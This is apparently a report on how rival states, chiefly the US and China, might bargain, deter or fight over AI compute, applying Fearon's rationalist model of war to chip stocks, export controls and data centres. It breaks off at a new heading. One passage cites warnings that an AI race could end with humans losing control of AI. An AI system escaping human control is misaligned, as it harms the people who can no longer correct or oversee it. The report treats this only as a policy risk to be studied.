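# Deterrence and bargaining over AI compute between rival states

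## What is AI compute, and why would rival states contest it?

AI compute is the specialised chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run artificial intelligence systems. A developer with more compute can train larger models and run more copies of them. Most of the world's compute is in the United States, with a much smaller share in China, and both governments treat it as a strategic good.

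A government that fears a rival's AI can do a good deal to limit the rival's computing hardware but little to limit its ideas, which spread through published papers, hired staff and stolen files. It can refuse to sell chips, offer to cap its own stock if the rival does the same, or threaten to destroy what the rival has built. Whether two states settle such a dispute or fight over it depends partly on the general logic of bargaining and partly on the physical properties of compute.

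### From chip factory to power supply

An AI chip is a processor that does huge amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. Several firms design such chips, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon and China's Huawei, but production depends on very few companies. TSMC, whose factories are mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the processor with data. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers expands, and in late 2025 the slowest were probably the memory makers.

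Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, cost about $34,000, and a frontier AI project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Compute is now usually measured in "H100-equivalents". One H100-equivalent is the amount of arithmetic that one H100 can do in theory, which allows a rough comparison between chips of different makes and ages.

A standard Nvidia cabinet is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 AI chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre. The chips produce so much heat that they need liquid cooling, and large chillers or cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Power comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines, or both, with diesel generators in reserve. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the outdoor equipment is so bulky that analysts can identify AI data centres in satellite images.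 A state therefore could not easily keep an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project secret.

The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Data centers* and *AI data centers updates* for the largest sites, with one big Chinese site for comparison.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Power for computing | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | $35.8bn (June 2026, at 946 MW) |
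| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | $39.3bn |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31.2bn |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 | $6.4bn |

A thousand megawatts would run a city the size of San Diego. The company disclosures cited in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* add up to at least 440,000 Nvidia chips at that site by June 2026, and it has grown since. Abilene has 302,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips along with some older ones, and Horinger has about 112,000 Huawei chips. These figures are estimates. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI reckons that about four in five of its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Even with that margin, Horinger gets much less compute for its power and money. It uses roughly a seventh of the power of Colossus 2 to get about an eighteenth of the compute, and each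 unit of compute there cost some $79,000, against $31,000 at Abilene.

Compute is also concentrated in a few places. Of the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers, the five largest account for more than a quarter of the total power capacity. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe data centres as attractive targets because they are large, fixed and expensive, and because they depend on local power, water and data lines that an attacker can hit instead. Such attacks are no longer hypothetical, since Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf in 2026.

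Replacing a lost site like Abilene could take around two years. Construction can go much faster (the company then called xAI reportedly built the first Colossus in 122 days), but a new building is of little use without chips, and most leading developers already want more than they can buy.

### Who holds the world's compute

The United States has far more AI compute than China, though the size of the gap depends on whether one counts chips by location or by owner. Using customs records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including the chips China makes for itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by owner, and estimates that Chinese firms held just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft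 and Oracle) held 71 percent.

Smuggling probably explains much of the gap between 5 and 10 percent. The ownership count excludes smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million, so adding the smuggled chips would raise China's share to about 9 percent. But Epoch's estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which leaves a lot of uncertainty for two states trying to bargain over their stocks.

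Neither count includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis from the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that in November 2026 these chips made up about a fifth of China's total compute and about a third of its compute in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. Most of the rented chips that outsiders can trace are in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

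### An unusual thing to fight over

States have long fought over land, ports and oil, and compute, like them, is worth having for its own sake. Companies sell what it produces, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that investment in data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4 percent of American GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share.

Compute is also a source of future power. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) compare AI to combat aircraft. A country that buys aircraft it cannot build depends on a supplier who may cut it off, and a country with many old aircraft may still lose to one with a few of the latest generation. Clancy and Naugle expect AI to work in much the same way, with total computing power and the ability to keep producing new generations of models as two measures of national strength. They assume rather than show that AI will become an instrument of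 national power, and their model contains no numerical simulation. Governments may still act on this assumption if they find it plausible.

Compute is harder to bargain over than a fishing ground, because how two states divide it may change which of them is stronger next year. Any division also becomes outdated quickly. The amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024, and a chip design is used to train frontier models for only about four years after its release. Two states could agree on a fair split of today's chips and find within a couple of years that most of the world's compute lies outside the agreement.

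Fighting over compute can also destroy it. A missile strike reduces a server hall to scrap, whereas a conquered province still has its fields and most of its people. An attack is therefore a poor way to acquire compute but a fairly good way to deny it to a rival, so the attacker benefits almost entirely from the rival's loss. There may be exceptions. Vogt and Kollars raise the possibility that China, if it invaded Taiwan, would try to seize the new data centres in the south of the island intact. But a war there would also endanger the chip factories on which both China and the United States rely. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in the chip supply as the United States is, which gives Beijing reason both to be cautious and to want its own factories.

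### Contesting compute without attacking it

Each state can increase its own compute or reduce its rival's. Clancy and Naugle list the inputs it can use to do either: chips, electricity, water, training data and skilled workers. So far the United States has focused mainly on chips. Since October 2022 it has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and with several allies it also restricts China's access to the memory and manufacturing equipment it would need to make such chips itself.

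The rules on finished chips have changed repeatedly. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip from the same generation as the H100. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the United States charged a 25 percent tariff on them as they passed through the country.

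The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argued against selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China on the grounds that three million of them in 2026 would give the country more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. But in July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

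By then much of the resistance came from China. Beijing wanted its companies to buy domestic chips and introduced its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that American licences allowed each approved company up to about 100,000 chips, and that Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, without saying why or for how long. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland.

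Chinese companies can use advanced chips located outside China, and American rules had largely allowed this. The Commerce Department had treated renting out computing power as a service outside export control, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts. The department reversed this position in a rule released on 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know that the site gives companies with Chinese parents access to more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule also covers chips already in place if their use changes. It requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). China's foreign ministry said that the rule broke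 understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures" in reply, VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reported.

The rule's effect is uncertain and depends heavily on enforcement. ChinaTalk's model suggests that each 10% of China's rented compute that the rule actually cuts off would set back China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The rule exempts chips that companies use only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next video in a feed, and a generous reading of that exemption could let a lot of compute through. The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects the department to clarify this.

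China's other response is to make its own chips, but these provide far less computing power than Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because each Huawei chip is much weaker, its output would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. The main obstacle is memory. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and with only Chinese-made memory its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei partly compensates for its weaker chips by linking 384 of them in one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard cabinet, but this doesn't increase the total computing power it produces.

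These numbers show that China is short of compute, yet Beijing is reluctant to admit the H200. Its reluctance makes more sense if Chinese leaders see dependence on an American supplier as a weakness that Washington could exploit later, and would rather have less compute for some years than risk that pressure. The stop-and-start history of the American licences has probably not changed their minds.

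### When states turn to threats

Export controls slow a rival down but do not stop it, so a government that thinks the danger great enough may consider force, or may have to discourage others from using it. Deterrence means discouraging an act by changing what the other side expects to happen if it acts. *Deterrence by denial* means making the act unlikely to succeed. For example, a state might surround its data centres with air defences so that a rival expects a drone raid to fail. *Deterrence by punishment* means threatening retaliation. A state might leave its data centres undefended but threaten to bomb the oil refineries of any state that attacks them. A threat to wreck a rival's AI project combines denial and punishment, since carrying it out would stop the project and cost the rival tens of billions of dollars. Proposals such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage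 any rival's bid for dominance, build on such threats.

A *preventive strike* is an attack that a state makes to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The standard case is Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. Israel acted because it expected Iraq to become more dangerous over the following years, though Iraq was not about to attack.

For AI, the worst version of that fear involves *superintelligence*, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all strategically important tasks. One example would be a system that designs weapons, breaks into computer networks and plans military campaigns better than the best human teams. (American officials have lately begun to use "super intelligence" as another name for AI in general, as in the November rule on rented chips, but this report uses the narrower meaning.) A state that had such a system before anyone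 else might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on every rival and keep that position. A state that could disable all its rivals' nuclear weapons at once, and prevent them from building more, would have one. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945 did not give the United States such an advantage, since the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on eastern Europe and tested its own bomb in 1949.

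## How does the offer-and-fight model of war apply to compute?

War destroys things that both sides want. If two states fight over a stock of chips and then divide whatever survives, they could have agreed on the same proportions beforehand and kept the chips, money and lives lost in the war. So for almost any war there is a settlement that both sides would have preferred at the outset, and the puzzle is why governments that weigh these losses do not reach it.

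Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that most conflicts are bargaining situations, because what each side can get depends on what the other decides to do. Even bitter opponents share an interest in avoiding damage to both. Schelling compared war to a strike. A union gains nothing by bankrupting the employer, and its most successful strike may be one that never happens, because the employer settles under the threat alone.

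In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why leaders would go to war if they act rationally and don't leave the harm to their soldiers and citizens. He found three popular answers inadequate. The lack of a world government to prevent wars doesn't explain why states choose such a destructive way to settle a dispute. A declining state's fear of a rising one isn't enough either, because the rising state has good reason to buy time with concessions. Nor is it enough that a state expects to gain more from a war than it would lose, because it might gain even more from a deal.

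Arguments about AI often explain why a state might attack, but not why it wouldn't reach a deal instead. For example, falling behind might give China a motive to bomb American data centres, but it doesn't explain why no concession from Washington would leave both countries better off than an attack would.

### Deriving the bargaining range

In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100. If they fight instead of agreeing on a split, each pays $20 for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each ($50 on average, less the $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

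The *offer-and-fight model* has the same structure. Two states, A and B, dispute a stock of compute whose total size is 1. A deal gives A a share *x* and leaves B with 1 − *x*. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount *a* and costs B an amount *b*. Each state's *war payoff*, meaning what it expects to get by fighting, is its chance of winning less its costs:

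A's war payoff = *p* − *a*

B's war payoff = 1 − *p* − *b*

A will accept any share of at least *p* − *a*. B will accept any deal that leaves it at least 1 − *p* − *b*, which means that A's share can be at most *p* + *b*. Both states therefore prefer a deal to war, or are at least indifferent, whenever

*p* − *a* ≤ *x* ≤ *p* + *b*

This is the *bargaining range*. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total cost of fighting, so the range exists as long as that total is above zero.

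Suppose that A has a 60 percent chance of winning and that war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. (All the probabilities, losses and damage figures in these examples are invented and are not estimates for any real war.) A's expected payoff from war is 0.5 and B's is 0.3, for a total of 0.8, whereas a deal lets them share the whole 1. Any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both.

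Fearon measures the costs *a* and *b* against the value of what is at stake, so a cost of 0.1 means a tenth of the value of controlling the entire stock. If both governments come to believe that compute is worth ten times as much, the same casualties and bills count for only 0.01 for each side, and the range shrinks to between 0.59 and 0.61. A deal is still possible, but a small error by either side could put an offer outside that range.

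The range doesn't guarantee a fair deal either. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same model to a conflict between people and AI systems, and notes that the model stops being interesting when one side is overwhelmingly stronger, as people are over ants, because the stronger side then loses almost nothing by fighting. Between states, if *p* were close to 1 and *a* close to 0, A would accept only a deal that gave it nearly the whole stock. Peace would still be possible, but B would regard the terms as surrender.

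### Who keeps the gain from peace

In the example, peace saves 0.2. The model gives all of it to the state that makes the offer.

Suppose B makes a single offer, and A must either accept it or fight. B offers 0.5, exactly A's war payoff. A gains nothing by refusing, so it accepts, and B keeps the other 0.5, which is 0.2 more than it expected from war. If A makes the offer instead, it keeps 0.7 and offers B its war payoff of 0.3, so A gets the extra 0.2. The responding state can only accept or fight, so it cannot bargain for more than its war payoff.

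Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that if both sides have complete information, the state making the offer always prefers to satisfy its opponent, however large the concession has to be. It gives the opponent what the opponent could get by fighting and keeps whatever the war would have wasted.

Real negotiators can make counter-offers, so they would probably divide the 0.2 between them. The range does not depend on who makes the first offer, but going first is valuable, and states may compete to do it. Schelling imagined two hagglers who bargain by letter, each trying to be first with a firm offer. If both sign before either letter arrives, they are bound to incompatible positions and there is no sale. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of the formal literature, gives a historical example. In the 1750s Britain and France both sent expeditions and built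 forts in the disputed Ohio valley to stake a claim. Neither government wanted a war, but their forces clashed and neither found a way to back down.

A finished data center may be the closest thing to a firm offer in bargaining over compute. Once a state has a million chips running in one, its rival must either accept the new division of compute or attack. Two states could easily make such offers to each other at the same time, since construction takes a year or two and neither can be sure what the other will finish.

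The model also rests on three assumptions that Fearon states. The states know that there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. They do not prefer gambling, meaning that they like half of the stake at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. And they can divide the stake as finely as they wish. Baliga and Sjöström add some simplifications that most such models share: each state acts as a single person, nobody misperceives anything, and one war settles the matter for good. The assumption that one war settles the matter fits compute badly, because the loser can order more chips.

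### When fighting destroys the prize

So far the winner has collected the stock intact. A war over data centres would wreck many of them, and this changes the sums. Powell includes such damage by letting war destroy a fraction *d* of the prize, so that the winner gets only 1 − *d*. If the other costs remain, the war payoffs become

A's war payoff = *p*(1 − *d*) − *a*

B's war payoff = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) − *b*

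The two states' expected payoffs from war add up to 1 − *d* − *a* − *b*, so the gain from peace rises from *a* + *b* to *d* + *a* + *b*. If war destroys 40 percent of the stock, A expects 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.26 from fighting, and B expects 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.14. A's share in a deal can now range from 0.26 to 0.86. This range is three times as wide as before because the buildings are fragile, so both states have more to lose from war.

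Damage to the prize is measured as a fraction of what is at stake, so unlike the other costs, it does not shrink relative to the stakes as they rise. If compute becomes ten times as valuable, *a* and *b* fall to 0.01, but the range still runs from 0.35 to 0.77.

This analysis assumes that each state values the amount of compute it ends up with, but a state might care only about its share relative to its rival. A winner that holds every surviving chip has 100 percent of what exists, however much of the stock the war destroyed. Destruction then harms neither side, *d* drops out of the calculation, and the range returns to 0.5 to 0.7. Its width of 0.2 comes entirely from the other costs of war. If those were also zero, the range would shrink to the single point 0.6 and the states would gain nothing from peace.

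States that think this way can see destruction as a benefit. Suppose that A has 75 units of compute and B has 25. If A destroys ten of B's units and loses none of its own, A's share rises from 75 to 83 percent without A adding any compute. If B then retaliates by destroying the same proportion of A's stock (40 percent, or 30 units), the shares return to 75 and 25 percent, but both states have less compute than they started with.

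Schelling regarded such pure opposition as a special case. For him, winning meant gaining by one's own standards, which need not mean beating the adversary. States probably value compute partly for its own uses and partly for the advantage it gives them over a rival. A chip that earns money or helps design drugs is useful however many the rival has, while one that helps plan a military campaign is useful mainly if the rival has fewer. The table includes a case where each state gives equal weight to the amount of compute it holds and its relative share.

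| Fighting destroys | What each state values | Range for A's share | Gain from peace | B's war payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Either | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 40% of the stock | The amount it holds | 0.26 to 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 40% of the stock | Amount and relative share equally | 0.38 to 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 40% of the stock | Relative share only | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

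The last column matters because states start with an existing division of compute. The United States has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute, so suppose A holds 0.75 and B holds 0.25. In the two rows where B's war payoff is 0.30, B would rather fight than accept this division, and A has to give up at least 0.05 to keep the peace. In the other two rows, B is better off keeping the existing division. The same unequal division can therefore be stable or dangerous, depending on whether the weaker state values compute for its uses or for how its holdings compare with its rival's.

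The position of the range also depends on whose victory would do more damage. If most of the stock is in A's territory, B could probably win only by wrecking much of it, whereas A could win and leave most of it standing. Suppose A's victory would destroy 20 percent of the stock and B's would destroy 70 percent. The average loss is still 40 percent and the range is still 0.60 wide, but it now runs from 0.38 to 0.98. B would gain little from a victory that left so little compute, so it will accept a very small share, provided that it values the amount of compute it gets.

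Fearon defines victory as getting to choose the outcome. That definition is useful for compute because an attack would rarely capture any chips. The winner would instead decide who may build data centres from then on, and how large they may be.

### What a state could offer

In a territorial dispute an offer is a line on a map. An offer of compute could take several forms.

A *chip licence* transfers compute directly. If A holds 75 of 100 units and sells 5 to B, A's share falls to 70 percent, which is just enough to satisfy B when B would otherwise fight. Washington made this kind of offer when it licensed the H200 for China, whatever its other aims. The model is limited because the receiver decides what an offer is worth, as Beijing's reluctance to take the chips shows.

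Under a *cap*, a state agrees to stop adding to its compute stock. If A froze its stock at 75 units while B built about seven more, A's share would again fall to 70 percent without any chips changing hands. *Delayed construction* works similarly. At the present rate of growth, a state that postpones its building programme by nine months ends up with roughly half the stock it would otherwise have had.

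Under *shared access*, the chips stay where they are and the rival can use some of them, or some of what they produce. Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, describes a version of this in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A state could make access to next-generation chips, chip design tools or large cloud services conditional on agreed safety and security standards. If the rival broke those standards, the supplier could stop exports or switch the hardware off remotely. Brundage also suggests rewards, such as early access to the commercial products of AI. The offer is safer to make because the supplier can withdraw it, but the rival will value it less for the same reason.

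A leading state might also keep its compute and promise not to use it in certain ways. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that American policymakers reduce the risk of preventive war by showing that they will not build AI that could easily trample other countries. Even a modest rise in rivals' confidence in this restraint could be enough to keep them from attacking. The paper argues only that restraint is plausible enough to weigh against other options. In the model, such a promise raises what B gets from peace without changing A's share of the chips.

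### Is compute divisible?

Some disputes seem to allow no compromise. If only two outcomes are possible, both may fall outside the bargaining range, and then two rational states could fight. Fearon accepts this *indivisibility* argument in principle but doubts that it explains many wars.

He gives three replies. First, most disputes have many parts, so states can compromise on some of them. Second, states can pay each other or link one dispute to another. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war over it. Third, when an object has to go to one side, the parties can take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid fighting each other.

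Computing hardware is easy to divide. Governments can count chips, companies already rent them out in small quantities, and the American rule on rented chips sets its limit at a tiny fraction of one large site's capacity. States can also separate owning compute from using it. Johnson (2026), in *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car?*, points to the Sinai peninsula as a precedent. Egypt wanted the land as its sovereign territory, and Israel wanted a buffer against invasion. Under the Camp David Accords, Egypt got the land back and multinational peacekeepers provided the buffer. A state might likewise keep its data centres and accept limits on what it runs in them.

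The power that comes from compute is harder to divide than the chips. A country may operate data centres on another's soil, outsiders can rarely tell what a site is doing, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, as Brundage points out. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two states could therefore agree to split chips 60–40 but have very different views of how much power each would get.

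### A race with one winner

A more serious objection is that compute may be divisible while what it leads to is not. *The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes one way this could happen, in which superintelligence gives its first owner a "wonder weapon" that overrides cyber defences and disables an enemy's command systems. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose an AI race, agree that at most one party could win it.

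Suppose this is right, and that the state with more compute reaches superintelligence first and takes everything. A 60–40 split then gives A the whole prize and B nothing. B expects 0.3 from war, so it fights. If B gets the larger share, A fights, because it expects 0.5 from war. No simple division of the chips prevents war, even though war is as wasteful as before.

Fearon's replies still apply. The winner could compensate the loser, for example with a share of the income from AI and guarantees for its territory, and B would accept any package worth more than 0.3 to it. The two states could also agree to a lottery. Both would do better than by fighting if the lottery gave A the prize with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, which is the same bargaining range as before, with probabilities in place of shares.

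Powell shows that this holds in general. War over an indivisible prize is a lottery with the added losses of fighting, so both states would be better off if they awarded the prize by a lottery with the same odds and did not fight. He compares this to two companies that choose binding arbitration because it gives each the same chance of winning as a court case but costs less. His argument also covers states that like to gamble. This matters for compute because, in a race with one winner, half the compute looks much less attractive than an even chance at all of it.

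A race to superintelligence that nobody attacks works like a lottery, although no government is likely to agree to an actual coin toss. The division of compute affects the odds. If having more chips makes a state more likely, but not certain, to finish first, then dividing the chips also divides the chances of winning. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on tamper-resistant AI chips, supports treating a chance of winning like a share of the prize. Its model of the race has only winning and losing, but it notes that, for states that judge by expected value, some probability of a very good outcome can represent a more gradual range of results. For those states, a secure 60 percent of a divisible prize is worth the same as a 60 percent chance of an indivisible one.

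The comparison makes racing look a little better than it is, because racing has dangers of its own. Rendall and colleagues warn that it encourages both sides to neglect safety and could end with humans losing control of AI altogether. Two states that understood this would want to agree on a slower pace as well as on each side's odds of winning.

Fearon thought that when leaders fail to find a compromise, the cause is usually domestic politics. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The rival candidates could in theory have taken turns, but this would have broken so many conventions that probably nobody suggested it. Similarly, a president who tells voters that whoever wins AI wins everything will find it hard to defend a deal for 60 percent of the compute.

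It is also doubtful that coming second in the race to advanced AI is worth nothing. In the Perry World House volume, Fearon argues that being first would not let a state conquer or dominate a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, but its nuclear forces still make it quite secure against invasion. To overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, the winner of the race would need either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse, and a rival could get around even a perfect missile shield by smuggling its bombs in.

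Others are less confident. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the opposite view in its title, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who worry that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that the winner will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, and that everyone is in danger if it does not, whoever wins.

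Fearon's argument is the stronger one on conquest, at least while both sides keep adapting their forces. A nuclear-armed state that came second could lose markets, influence and disputed territory, but it would keep its independence, so the prize is still divisible. His argument also changes the meaning of *p*. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the chance of winning depends on how much each side cares as well as how strong it is.

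In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that deterrence depends less on the actual consequences of advanced AI than on what decision-makers expect them to be. If both governments are convinced that second place is worthless, they will bargain on that basis, whether or not they are right.

### Why rational states still fight

If a bargaining range almost always exists, something else must stop states from reaching a deal within it. Fearon finds two main reasons. The first is *private information*. Each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a motive to exaggerate. The second is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able to break it and will want to. Powell treats indivisible prizes as a commitment problem too, because states could award such a prize by lottery only if the loser could be relied on to let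 the winner take it.

Neither reason makes war certain. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Some scholars doubt that the model describes real decisions well. Johnson reports a dispute over Vietnam. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, believed he was following the model's logic when he used threats as signals, but the political scientist John Garofano argues that the model does not explain how that war escalated.

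## What happens to the offer when relative power is uncertain?

So far we have assumed that the state making an offer knows the least its rival would accept. A government bargaining over compute would have to guess, because its rival has private information about its own strength and resolve. A cautious government can offer enough to satisfy even a strong rival. A bolder one can offer less and keep more for itself if the rival is weak, but a strong rival would reject that offer and go to war.

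### A demand the rival may refuse

Suppose that A makes a single offer and that fighting would subtract 0.1 from each side's payoff. B is either weak or strong, and only B knows which.

| | Weak B | Strong B |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning a war | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| A's war payoff | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B's war payoff | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Largest share B will let A have | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A has two sensible choices. If it makes a safe demand of 0.5 for itself, B accepts whether it is weak or strong. If it makes a tough demand of 0.8, a weak B accepts but a strong B fights, and A can expect only 0.3 from the fight. Any demand in between would still provoke a strong B and get less from a weak one. In a dispute over compute, the safe demand might be that B stops building when it has half as much compute as A, and the tough demand might be that B stops building today.

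Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B is weak. The tough demand is worth 0.8*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) to A, which is more than 0.5 when *q* is above 0.4. So A makes the tough demand if it thinks B is more than 40 percent likely to be weak.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. If B is weak, the tough demand gains A the gap between its two chances of winning, here 0.3. If B is strong, A loses everything that peace would have saved, which is *a* + *b*. A therefore makes the tough demand when

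*q* > (*a* + *b*) / (gap in *p* + *a* + *b*)

Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, derives an equivalent condition, which reduces to this one if every war is decisive.

There is no war when *q* is below the threshold of 0.4. Above it, war breaks out whenever B is strong, so the risk of war is 1 − *q*. The risk jumps from zero to almost 60 percent as *q* passes 0.4, then falls to 10 percent when A is 90 percent sure that B is weak. War is most likely when A is only just confident enough to gamble. It is still wasteful, since A and a strong B would both have preferred any deal that gave A between 0.3 and 0.5.

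The threshold depends heavily on what is at stake and on how much a war would destroy.

| Situation | A gambles if *q* is above | Highest risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 40% | 60% |
| A's chances are 0.6 and 0.5 instead of 0.7 and 0.4 | 67% | 33% |
| Compute is ten times as valuable | 6% | 94% |
| Fighting destroys 40% of the compute | 77% | 23% |
| Compute is ten times as valuable and fighting destroys 40% of it | 70% | 30% |

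When compute is ten times as valuable, the costs of war matter so little that A will risk war even if it thinks B is very probably strong. Fragile data centres make A more cautious, because it loses much more if its demand leads to war. But this effect disappears if A cares only about its share relative to B's. The probability that B is weak at which A will risk war then falls back to 40 percent, or to 6 percent when compute is ten times as valuable.

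A war can also settle who controls compute for years afterwards. Debs models this with two rounds of bargaining, in which the winner of a decisive war takes everything in both. If the second round matters as much as the first, the threshold in the original example falls from 40 to 25 percent, because the winner takes both prizes by fighting only one war. Debs finds that the temptation is even greater when A is much stronger than B. A weak B then fears collapsing in the first round of fighting, so it will accept worse terms, and A has more to gain by demanding them.

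A can face this gamble even when both sides agree about their military strength. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. Fearon shows that they can also begin when both sides agree on the odds of winning but A doesn't know how much B cares about the issue, or how much suffering B would bear to get its way.

### Why a strong state can't just say so

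A strong B could try to avoid war by telling A that it is strong, but a weak B would say the same thing, since passing for strong would raise its share from 0.2 to 0.5. Fearon proves that if B loses nothing by making a statement, A will in general make the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war will be the same as if B had kept quiet. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

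B can convince A that it is strong only by doing something a weak state would not want to copy. Suppose the two would split the savings from peace equally if A knew B's strength. A strong B would then get 0.6, and a weak B would get 0.3. A strong B can get 0.5 by fighting, so it will give up at most 0.1 to prove its strength. A weak B would give up as much as 0.3 to pass as strong, because it would then get 0.6 instead of 0.3. The action therefore works as a signal only if a strong B would lose less than 0.1 by taking it and a weak B would lose more than 0.3.

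Fearon lists five common signals of this kind: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would hurt leaders politically at home if they broke them. Some of these signals are convincing partly because they raise the risk of war. A state may even fight a war it expects to lose to show that it is hard to subdue.

A new data centre signals little besides a state's wealth, since it costs a state with mediocre algorithms about as much as one with excellent algorithms. A demonstration of an advanced AI system is harder to fake, but it can also give away the advantage it is meant to prove. If B shows that its AI can break into A's power grid, A will look for the flaw and fix it.

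Japan had this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan couldn't explain its plan of attack without making the plan less likely to work. According to Fearon, most historians who have studied the case think Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to.

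### How both sides can expect to win

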